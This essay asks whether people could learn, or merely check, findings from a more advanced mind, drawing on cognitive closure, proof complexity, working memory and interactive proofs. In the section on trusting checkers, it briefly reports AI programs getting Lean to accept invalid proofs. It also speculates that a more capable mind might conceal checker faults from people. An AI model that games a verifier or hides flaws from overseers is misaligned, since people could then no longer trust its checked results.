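The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further than Dennett and argued in 2003 that McGinn's position is incoherent. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) explains Kriegel's reasoning with the question "What is John's weight?" Someone who understands it knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer, even if it is wrong, and that "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that understanding any problem involves understanding its possible solutions in the same way. Rats are not puzzled by trigonometry, because they understand neither its problems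 nor its solutions. So if people understand the problem of consciousness, they must be able to understand a solution, and if they don't, they have no basis for declaring it insoluble. Kriegel is not optimistic, however, and thinks we have no clue about consciousness or about why we lack one.

Demircioğlu has replied to both philosophers. In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), Demircioğlu separates closure that results from a lack of language from closure that does not. Some animals are colour-blind, but not because they fail to understand questions about red. If animals have limits that language would not remove, humans may have some too. In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), Demircioğlu replies to Kriegel. On Bevandić's account of this reply, a child can ask where something is without being able to understand every possible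 answer, since some might involve the theory of relativity. Likewise, a person who can count only to ten can still ask what John weighs. If people really cannot state the problem of consciousness clearly, that may be because they lack the concepts needed to solve it, as McGinn's theory would lead us to expect.

Demircioğlu seems right that closure is at least coherent. Someone can know what sort of answer a question calls for without having every concept the answer might use. But his example of colour-blindness concerns an experience rather than an explanation. A colour-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of red light, learn how other people's eyes respond to it and predict which apples they will call red. No part of the physics is closed to her, even though she lacks the experience. The example therefore supports McGinn's case about consciousness more than Schwartz's case about physics.

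### Combining tools without limit

Boudry and colleagues doubt that the limits of other animals tell us much about our own. They suggest that an animal's mind may be like an adding machine, which does only a few fixed things, while human minds and their tools are more like a universal computer. People can combine their tools and use one new idea to reach another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. A student can therefore get from throwing a ball to a rough picture of the atom in two steps, and replace that picture when she is ready for a better one.

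McGinn might reply that tools add power but not new kinds of thought. He compares our mental limits to our inability to fly, and Vlerick responds that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Vlerick also argues that tools have already changed the way people think. Immanuel Kant believed that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but Albert Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently.

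Still, an endless supply of new ideas need not include every idea. Someone who starts at 2 and keeps adding 2 will never run out of new numbers but will never reach 7. On Chomsky's view, people can likewise produce endlessly many sentences, but only in grammars of the human kind. Boudry and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a hard limit, but they think inquiry is more likely to slow down gradually, because people have so often found ways around apparent limits. That record is a good reason for optimism about physics and mathematics, though it covers only the ideas that people managed to form.

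### How a closed mind could find out

Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who believe in closure. They say that anyone who claims a problem is closed to us would have to show that no combination of tools could help, including tools nobody has invented yet. They also see a paradox in McGinn's claim that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness, because he would need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure of that.

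The demand for proof is reasonable, but the paradox is less serious than it looks, because people can know that something exists without being able to conceive of it. McGinn (2021) points out in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* that he can refer to the experience of a bat in front of him even though he has no concept of what that experience is like.

A mind can even discover that it lacks something. Suppose a colour-blind man has two tomatoes that look the same to him. He shows them to ten friends, one at a time, and all ten pick the same one as ripe. After a few more trials with other tomatoes, he has excellent evidence of a difference he cannot see. An alien could give people similar evidence by making correct predictions that no human theory can match. This would show that the alien knew something people did not, but it would not show that people were unable to learn it.

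To show that, the alien would also have to try to teach its theory and fail. McGinn describes the long failure to explain consciousness as "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and the same would be true of a few failed lessons, since the teacher might be bad or the time too short. The evidence would be stronger if every student got stuck at the same step, ten more years of study made no difference, and another species with no better memory got past that step easily. It would still never be conclusive, because some new notation might get the students past the step.

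A good theory of the human mind could, in principle, show whether some truths are closed to us, even if we never met a more intelligent alien. Learning theory has a formal counterpart of closure, in which the right answer is missing from the set of hypotheses a learner can consider. But nobody knows which hypotheses humans can consider. McGinn once conjectured that people can understand things only by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws that combine them. Vlerick objects that sciences based on statistics, such as epidemiology, do not seem to work this way. More recently, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn conceded that the explanations people have suggested for closure are "not very impressive".

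## The view that time, memory and length set the real limits

Even if no truth is closed to human minds, people could fail to learn what an alien knows because the explanation is too long. If the shortest explanation of a finding takes 200 years to read, nobody will follow it, however easy each step is. Someone who holds this view does not have to choose between Deutsch and McGinn, because the practical limits are the length of an explanation compared with a human life and how much of it a reader can keep in mind at once.

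### When a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that some differences in amount are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind. His examples include the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length, and the difference between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

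Aaronson's field, complexity theory, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers on paper takes about n² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work, which is manageable. But if a task takes 2ⁿ steps, adding 1 to n doubles the work, and adding 10 multiplies it by about a thousand.

Our ordinary idea of knowledge seems to depend on this distinction. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, although the answer follows from the rules. When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, and a computer could eventually find it, but nobody would call it a known prime. He suggests that this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of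 the first number but not the second. He thinks that knowing something often means having a method that gives answers in a reasonable time. By that standard, owning a book too long to finish in a lifetime would not amount to knowing what was in it.

Following an answer can be far easier than finding it. Most people need a while to find the prime factors of 1,591, but they can soon confirm that 43 times 37 is 1,591. The logician Kurt Gödel raised the same issue about proofs in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. If a proof is a string of 1,000 zeros and ones, a computer that tried every such string would have 2^1000 to check, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. (Gödel saw that a much faster method might exist, and we still don't know whether one does.) Yet a person could read the right string in an afternoon,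 so a teacher who already had the proof could save us nearly all of the work. A finding may therefore be hopelessly hard to make and still easy to learn, as long as the explanation itself isn't too long.

### A lifetime's reading

A simple calculation shows how much one person can read in a working life. The reader who needed 57 years for ten million steps worked every day. At the same pace, but working 250 days a year, she would get through 120,000 lines a year and 6 million in 50 years. A line a minute is slow for routine algebra and fast for difficult mathematics, but the exact rate doesn't matter much.

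If an alien had a numbered series of findings to teach, the shortest explanation of finding n might take n² lines or 2ⁿ lines. The table gives the last finding whose explanation people could read in each case.

| Readers | Lines in 50 years | Last finding, at n² lines | Last finding, at 2ⁿ lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 2,449 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 6 billion | 77,459 | 32 |
| 8 billion | 48 quadrillion | about 219 million | 55 |

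If the length of explanations grows exponentially, all of humanity reading full time for 50 years would get only 33 findings further than one person. No individual would have followed the whole of the last explanation, since each reader would have seen only a few million lines of it.

Exponential growth would limit the alien as well. If it read a million times as fast as a person and lived as long, it could reach finding 42, only 20 beyond a human reader. On this view, the findings an alien could understand and we could not are those whose explanations are too long for us but not for it, and there might be very many of them.

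### How a new concept shortens a proof

The length of the shortest explanation depends on which concepts the reader has. Aaronson gives the example of a computer program that must decide whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. Standard programs of the time tried one arrangement after another, which took an exponential number of steps. A person doesn't need to try the arrangements, because they can see that 1,000 holes can take at most 1,000 pigeons.

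The American logician George Boolos found a far more extreme case, which he published in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set it out in full. If we read Boolos's symbols as whole numbers, there are five premises about a function f and a property D:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
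- The number 1 has property D.
- If a number has property D, so does the next number.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This seems obvious, because anyone who counts up from 1 will eventually reach f(5, 5), and every number on the way has D. The direct proof shows that 2 has D, then that 3 has D, and so on, with one step for each number.

The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The function is related to Ackermann's. In the first row, f(1, y) is 2y, and in the second, f(2, y) is 2^y. In the third row, f(3, 5) is 2^65,536. In the fifth, f(5, 3) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below it, and f(5, 5) is far larger than that. The direct proof would need more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody could write it out.

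The direct proof is in first-order logic, which allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. Boolos showed that without lemmas (results proved once and then reused), the proof needs roughly f(5, 5) steps. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that allowing lemmas would not help, because the lemma the proof needs is about all properties, which first-order logic cannot express.

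Second-order logic does allow statements about all properties, or equivalently about all sets of numbers. Boolos's short proof needs two ideas. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and also contains the number after each of its members. We can call a number reachable if it belongs to every inductive set. The proof then goes as follows:

1. By the last two premises, the numbers with property D form an inductive set. Every reachable number therefore has D.
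2. The first row of f contains only reachable numbers as long as y is reachable, because it starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
3. If one row contains only reachable numbers, so does the next. The next row also starts at 2, and by the third premise each later value in it is a value from the row before, at a reachable position.
4. Using step 3 four times takes us from the first row to the fifth. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5), and it therefore has D.

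A patient reader can follow this in a few minutes. Benzmüller and colleagues wanted to know which part of it was hard for a machine to find, so they gave the problem to several automatic theorem provers that work in higher-order logic. None of them could solve it without help. Once given two definitions much like the ones above, the provers found the lemmas and the short proof by themselves. With the two definitions combined into one, a prover called E needed only a few milliseconds.

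For those programs, nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the right definition. If an alien's findings are like this, its most useful lesson might be one new concept, after which people could work out the rest. But this is a favourable case, because Boolos's definitions combine notions that logicians already had. His inference therefore does not show that people could learn a concept of the kind McGinn has in mind.

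### Theorems that have no short proof

Gödel discovered in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs as much as second-order logic shortens Boolos's. One example is a proof of the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and the proof could be used to show this within Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic never contradicts itself, the sentence is true and has no short proof. It does have a very long one, which goes through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none of them proves the sentence. But if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument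 in this paragraph becomes a proof that takes up less than a page.

Gödel also claimed that moving from one order of arithmetic to the next, for instance from statements about numbers to statements about sets of numbers, can shorten some proofs without limit. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this. For any computable function f, some theorem has a proof of length n in the higher system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the lower one.

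Pudlák (1998) points out in *The Lengths of Proofs* that no computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a machine could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit, and Turing and others showed in the 1930s that no such machine can exist. So in any given formal system to which their result applies, some fairly short theorems have only enormously long proofs. A stronger system shortens some of those proofs, but it also has fairly short theorems whose proofs are all enormously long.

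A new axiom also has to be believable. Most mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but an alien might offer a one-page proof based on an axiom that seemed obvious to it and not to us. We could follow every line and learn only that the theorem is true if the axiom is.

### How much a reader can hold in mind

A reader who has time for a long proof must also remember what she needs from earlier pages. Working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment, is small. The psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put the figure at about four chunks, meaning groups that a person treats as one thing. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises 911 as an emergency number, 007 as James Bond, and so on.

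*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) explains chunks by comparing working memory to a short list of addresses. Each place in the list holds a pointer to details in long-term memory, so the letters IBM can take up as little room as a single letter. Mathematical definitions also let people form chunks. A student who has learned what an inductive set is can hold the idea as one chunk and recall the details only when a step depends on them.

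Chunks can contain other chunks. If a reader can hold four in mind at once, and each unpacks into four more, eleven levels are enough to organise about 4 million lines and twelve levels about 17 million. So a small working memory does not rule out understanding a proof that takes a lifetime to read, as long as the proof divides up neatly. But the reader has to learn all the chunks, which takes up some of the same 50 years.

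Chunking also works less well than this sum suggests. In one experiment that Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe, people who had to recall words in exact order did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs they had learned beforehand, as if the limit were eight words and the pairing had not helped. In another, with looser scoring, people did about as well with six pairs as with six single words, which is what a limit on chunks would predict. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* reports that longer lists are harder even when the number of chunks stays the same, perhaps because large chunks sometimes fall apart. Psychologists also disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of places. Some think it is a single resource that people spread more thinly over more items, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains.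 These experiments test unaided memory, though, and someone reading a proof can look back at the page.

### Whether quality is more than speed and memory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides superior minds into three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third kind, a quality superintelligence, as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

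A faster mind has a larger reading budget because it reads more lines in the same time, and a collective has a larger one because its members divide the lines among themselves. Dividing them helps less when each step depends on the one before. For this reason, Bostrom suggests that a quality superintelligence, and perhaps a fast one, could solve some problems that a collective could not.

Quality is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a LessWrong reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, says it is not obvious how to multiply a mind's quality by some factor, as we can with speed. Bostrom explains quality by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability.

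Some of what looks like a difference in quality between minds may be a difference in memory. A mind that can hold four ideas at once has six pairs to compare, while a mind that can hold 40 has 780. The larger mind might notice at a glance a connection that people had missed for centuries. Yet a person with a list of the 40 ideas could go through all the pairs in just over four hours, at three a minute, and she would find the same connection if she recognised it when she came to it.

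Boolos's inference suggests that quality can also mean having the right concepts, which is different from being fast or having a good memory. A mind that knew only first-order logic could not finish the direct proof in practice even if it became a trillion times faster, whereas a student with the concept of an inductive set can reach the same conclusion in a few minutes. But someone can teach the student that concept, and then her ordinary speed is enough. Even if a quality superintelligence were extraordinarily good at inventing concepts, people might still be able to learn them from it. Its quality would stop it from teaching us only if we could not acquire some of its concepts, and McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether there are concepts we cannot acquire.

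Bostrom thinks all three kinds have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. But this claim is about what they could achieve, not what their makers would understand.

### Proofs that could outlast their readers

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. It came as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading the Lean version at a line a minute would take just over five years of full-time work.

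That is well within the budget. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Gamburd accepts that people can presumably read the text, although nobody was known to have read all of it when he wrote. He is more worried that machines will soon produce proofs with so many cases and connections that nobody could fathom them "in a single human life". He expects this because developers reward these systems when a proof checker accepts their work, and nothing in the training favours proofs that people can read.

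The usual reply is that the first explanation of a result is rarely the shortest. In 1799 the Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula of the familiar kind solves equations of the fifth degree. It was nearly a complete proof, but most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that as people come to understand a new result and work it into their own methods, they eventually give the theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

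There is good evidence that first AI proofs are longer than they need to be. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined 96 of OpenAI's formal projects and measured how much shorter the proofs could be if each repeated piece appeared only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving, against 73 per cent in mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics written by people. In 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid and finds that AI systems tend to build up from basic tools where people would cite a later result. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, who produced a 60,000-page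 proof of the hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, said he would bet that most of it was unnecessary.

However, removing repetition will not be enough if explanations get much longer. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more automated steps, and that without those steps they are no more compressible than human ones. If the nth finding took 2ⁿ lines to explain, cutting every explanation to a third of its length would let a reader follow only one or two more findings. Even a saving like Abel's, which made the proof about 80 times shorter, would add only six or seven. Boolos's kind of saving, which comes from a new concept, has no such limit, but nobody can count on finding the concept.

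We also can't assume that a more advanced mind would find a proof for us. Aaronson explains that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Tao says that working a result into its definitive form is the slowest stage and the one least suited to AI, and he expects new proofs to accumulate faster than people can digest them.

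Gamburd's warning is also difficult to confirm in any particular case. Showing that a finding is out of reach would require a proof that it has no short explanation, and a long first proof does not establish that. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove such things only about artificial statements, or about natural ones in very weak systems. He wanted to know whether the four-colour theorem, whose known proofs are all long, could have a short one, but he considered that a very distant goal. Ruffini's readers likewise could not have known that six pages would be enough.

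## The view that checking can stand in for understanding

People who cannot follow an alien's finding may still be able to confirm that it is true and use it. On this view, a more advanced intelligence would not have to teach us much. It could give us its results with a way to test them, and people could get by with checking, the lowest of the four degrees of taking up a finding.

People can confirm a number's factors or a formal proof without trusting whoever found them. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have found that a weak checker can also test a much stronger prover's claims, even when no available proof is short enough to read.

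### How a weak checker can test a powerful prover

Aaronson describes a wizard, Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Merlin wants to convince King Arthur, who has only ordinary powers, that two graphs are different. A graph here is a set of dots, some joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if moving the dots around, with their lines still attached, can turn one into the other.

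Suppose graph G has six dots joined in a single ring and graph H has six dots joined in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every dot has two neighbours, but they are different graphs because G is in one piece and H is in two. Arthur can see this for himself. If each graph had 10,000 dots, he might have no idea where to look for a difference. Merlin could show him every possible rearrangement of G and point out that none of them matches H, but the number of rearrangements has more than 35,000 digits. The computer scientists Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson noticed that Merlin can let Arthur test him instead:

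1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. He shuffles the dots of the graph he has chosen and sends Merlin the result.
3. Merlin says which graph Arthur started with.
4. They repeat this as often as Arthur likes, with a new toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the graphs are different, Merlin can always answer correctly. In the small example, he only has to see whether the shuffled graph is in one piece or two. But if G and H were the same graph, a shuffled copy of one would look exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, and Merlin could not work out how the coin had landed, however intelligent he was. He would have to guess and would be wrong half the time. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

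Arthur does not need to trust Merlin or know how he finds his answers, but he must be sure that Merlin cannot see the coin. Aaronson points out that this is an assumption about the physical world, not mathematics, and people might find it hard to be sure of it with an alien whose technology they did not understand.

Arthur also learns nothing about why the graphs differ. Merlin only tells him which graph he started with, which he already knew. He cannot convince a friend afterwards, because the friend couldn't tell whether Arthur had written the correct answers himself. The same three computer scientists showed that, as long as certain codes are hard to break, anyone who has an ordinary proof of a theorem can convince others that they have one while revealing nothing about the proof except roughly how long it might be.

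In principle, people could test a proof that would take 200 years to read. Any formal proof can be rewritten in a format that spreads an error throughout the text. A checker can then become confident that the proof is valid by looking at only 10 or 20 bits (zeros and ones), chosen at random in the right way. Some of the newer methods would be a poor choice for checking a more advanced intelligence's proofs, because they assume that the prover lacks the computing power to fake a convincing argument.

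### What the question has to be like

In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved which claims a prover with unlimited computing power can establish in conversations like Merlin's, if the checker has a reasonable amount of time. They are exactly the claims that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs and PSPACE for problems that a computer can solve with that much memory.

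One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do, so on a large board it would be too long for anyone to read. But an alien could answer a manageable number of partly random questions and so convince us that the first player can force a win. We would then know who can win without knowing how, although we could ask the alien for each move as we played.

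The theorem applies only to questions precise enough for a computer to settle in principle. Nobody knows how to put "Will this treaty keep the peace?" in that form. Even in mathematics, it can take a long time to state a question properly. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the answer is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a hollow space inside. Euler had not thought of excluding such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to work out which solids the formula was about.

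An alien's proof might be flawless but prove something slightly different from what people wanted proved. A proof checker would not detect the difference, because it compares the proof only with the formal statement. People can therefore rely on a proof without understanding it, but they have to understand the statement it proves.

### How much people already take on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that most of what anyone knows already depends on findings they cannot understand. This is a reply to the objection that a person who relies on such a finding does not really know it. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, though he had never examined the evidence. He also believed relativity theory, though after struggling with calculus as a student he suspected that he could never follow the case for it, however long he tried. He thought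 such beliefs were rational because, if one person has good evidence for a claim and a second person has good reason to think so, the second person also has good reason to believe the claim.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million pictures to find the 47 events they wanted. In a paper like this, many authors could not say how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or only the team as a whole knows the result.

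Relying on an alien would differ from a physicist's reliance on colleagues whose work she could not do herself. Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In his example that is always a human being, but here it would be the alien. He adds that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who may be biased or lying, and that other experts are much better at detecting bias or lies. An alien far ahead of us would have no such peers on Earth. This is why checking is so important to the view. If Merlin passes Arthur's test, Arthur has good reason to believe him whatever his motives are.

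### Trusting the checker

People who rely on a check must still trust the procedure, and philosophers have argued about what kind of trust this is since the four-colour theorem became the first famous theorem to be proved by computer. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and its error went unnoticed for 11 years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a correct proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of 1,482 arrangements of regions. Their computers then confirmed that the smallest such map could not contain any of these arrangements, so no map needs a fifth colour. This took about 1,200 hours of computer time, according to their own account, which Gamburd quotes.

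In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had made mathematics partly an experimental science. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) explains, he thought our knowledge of the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. This is a claim about equipment, like the claim that a telescope works. Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem but denied that they know it by pure reasoning.

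Other philosophers replied that traditional proofs depend on evidence of this kind too. Someone who works through a 300-page proof by hand relies on her memory, her concentration and earlier theorems she has not checked. Kempe's readers relied on such things and accepted a flawed proof for 11 years. The reply seems right, and it implies that the two kinds of proof differ only in degree.

The amount of software people have to trust has also shrunk. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, which the small central part of a program called Coq could check. Anyone who trusts that part does not have to trust the programs that helped to find the proof. People could not use the longest proofs without checkers of this general kind. In 2016 three researchers solved a problem about colouring whole numbers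 with a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a program has verified and nobody has read. Reading it full time at a line a minute would take a person about 20 million years.

A small checker can still have faults. DeMillo and Lipton report that AI programs recently got Lean to accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An independently written checker also missed the errors. Programmers can repair such faults once they know about them, but a mind much more capable than ours might find the next one first and have no reason to tell us. Arthur's test is safer in this respect because his part consists of little more than tossing a coin and shuffling dots.

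### What mathematicians want besides the answer

Even a perfect checker would leave many mathematicians unsatisfied. William Thurston (1994) argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that their real work is to find ways for people to understand mathematics. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because mathematicians knew the theorem was true but still wanted to understand why, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared them to people who use a new computer to print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise they have no use for the list.

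The later history of the theorem supports him. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that six mathematicians posted another computer proof in March, half a century after the first. It checks 8,202 arrangements, far more than Appel and Haken's, but it also provides a much faster way to colour a map. For n regions, the number of steps grows in proportion to n log n instead of n², so a million regions take roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The team found this method by studying parts of maps that earlier proofs had ignored. They would have had no reason to do so if they had only wanted to know that four colours are enough. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still hopes for a proof that needs no computer.

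*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) makes a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. If a machine had produced an incomprehensible proof in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, apply the same distinction to the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof was certified in November 2026. The certification gave mathematicians public grounds for accepting the proof but did not explain why the argument works.

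Answers can discourage people from seeking understanding. As a young man, Thurston quickly proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and some were advising students to avoid it, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed this partly on his papers, which were hard to learn from, and partly on his own belief that people mainly wanted answers. They also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to get credit for their own theorems.

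A checked result can still be useful. An engineer can apply a theorem without knowing why it is true. But she may not be able to adapt its proof to a new problem, so she would have to go back to the alien each time, as the Hex player has to ask for every move.

### Confirming a treatment

Checking is much harder outside mathematics. Replying to Thurston in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn (1994) remarked that other sciences have far less effective tools for establishing that a result is reliable. Suppose the alien gives us the formula for a drug and says it cures a disease. No proof checker can confirm this, because nobody can write down a complete description of the human body for it to work from. Doctors would have to give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results.

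Drug trials build confidence slowly. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. To be equally confident that it affects fewer than one in a million, they would need about three million patients. Arthur can make his risk of being fooled a thousand times smaller with ten more rounds. These are not quite the same kind of risk, but the amount of extra checking needed grows much faster for trials. Extra patients also cannot speed up the discovery of a harm that takes 20 years to appear.

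People can use a medical finding without fully understanding it, as they have used many older technologies. Doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes for decades, and researchers still lack a full account of how it works. The biologist Matthew Carter uses this example in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), but he cautions that metformin emerged from a long series of human efforts, from herbal medicine through chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. AI systems, by contrast, might express their findings in concepts that do not correspond to ours, and produce more of them than any institution could sort through. Carter calls this the legibility problem and warns that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed."

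Metformin is a counterexample to Carter's warning if interpreting a discovery means knowing how it works. But doctors still had to know how to make the drug, who should take it, how much to give and what would count as success. The warning is convincing if it refers to this more modest kind of understanding. The drug's history also gave researchers reasons to think it was worth testing. If an alien proposed 100,000 new drugs at once, people could not run a proper trial of each. Unless they understood something of how the drugs worked, they would have to rely on the alien's advice about where to start. Carter suggests building separate AI systems to explain findings to people, not to make new ones.

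### Scientists who only interpret

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, Ted Chiang (2000) imagines how scientists might live with findings they cannot understand. The very short story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans" with enhanced minds, who now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human scientists study cryptic translations of metahuman research or take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. Some observe a metahuman laboratory from a distance, using a detector that metahumans invented and human scientists cannot explain.

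Checking still works in this world. Experiments have confirmed one team's reading of some ten-year-old metahuman papers on genetics, and the editor says nobody denies the benefits of metahuman science. Yet he thinks human research should continue, because metahumans may overlook things that matter only to humans. His example is a treatment that would let adults gradually raise their own minds to the metahuman level, which metahumans might never think of because they already have such minds. An advanced intelligence that answered every question people asked might leave the same kind of gap, since people who understood little of its science would often not know what to ask.

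## Whether human mental capacity has changed in 50,000 years

The metahumans in Chiang's story think better than their parents because doctors altered their genes. On the usual view, people today know far more than people did 50,000 years ago without any such genetic change, and the story of the adopted girl who becomes a physicist depends on this view. It could be wrong if inborn abilities have evolved since then. It could also be incomplete, because culture may affect how well people think as well as what they think about.

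### Where the date comes from

The 50,000-year date comes in large part from the archaeologist Richard Klein. People with modern or nearly modern skeletons lived in Africa long before then, but Klein argued in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995) that what they left behind looks just like what Neanderthals left. He saw a major difference only beginning 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, when the first indisputable ornaments appeared and people began making standard kinds of objects from bone, ivory and shell.

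Because skeletons had changed so long before behaviour did, Klein suspected that the brain had changed in a way skulls do not show. In a 2000 article (excerpted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout), he proposed that "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation" led to both modern behaviour and the spread of modern humans.

If Klein is right, a girl from 40,000 years ago would have the mutation and could become a physicist, but one from 100,000 years ago would lack it and perhaps could not. Much of the evidence against Klein implies that modern abilities are older than he thought, which makes the adopted girl's success more likely.

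Genetics seemed to support Klein for a while. People with a damaged copy of the FOXP2 gene have trouble with speech and language, and in 2002 researchers in Germany reported that the human version differs from the chimpanzee's. Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented this as support for his theory. But in 2007 some of the same researchers found the human version in Neanderthals, so it is probably far older than 50,000 years. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, report that common variants of the gene do not seem to explain why some people have better language skills than others.

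### Older finds and older ancestors

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that archaeologists saw a revolution because they knew Europe much better than Africa. Modern humans arrived in Europe with habits they had already developed, so the new objects appear there almost at once. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance trade appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and sites far apart. Klein also thought the change began in Africa, so the dispute is mainly about how sudden it was. Later finds favour a gradual change. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, for example, people engraved regular patterns on pieces of ochre about 77,000 years ago.

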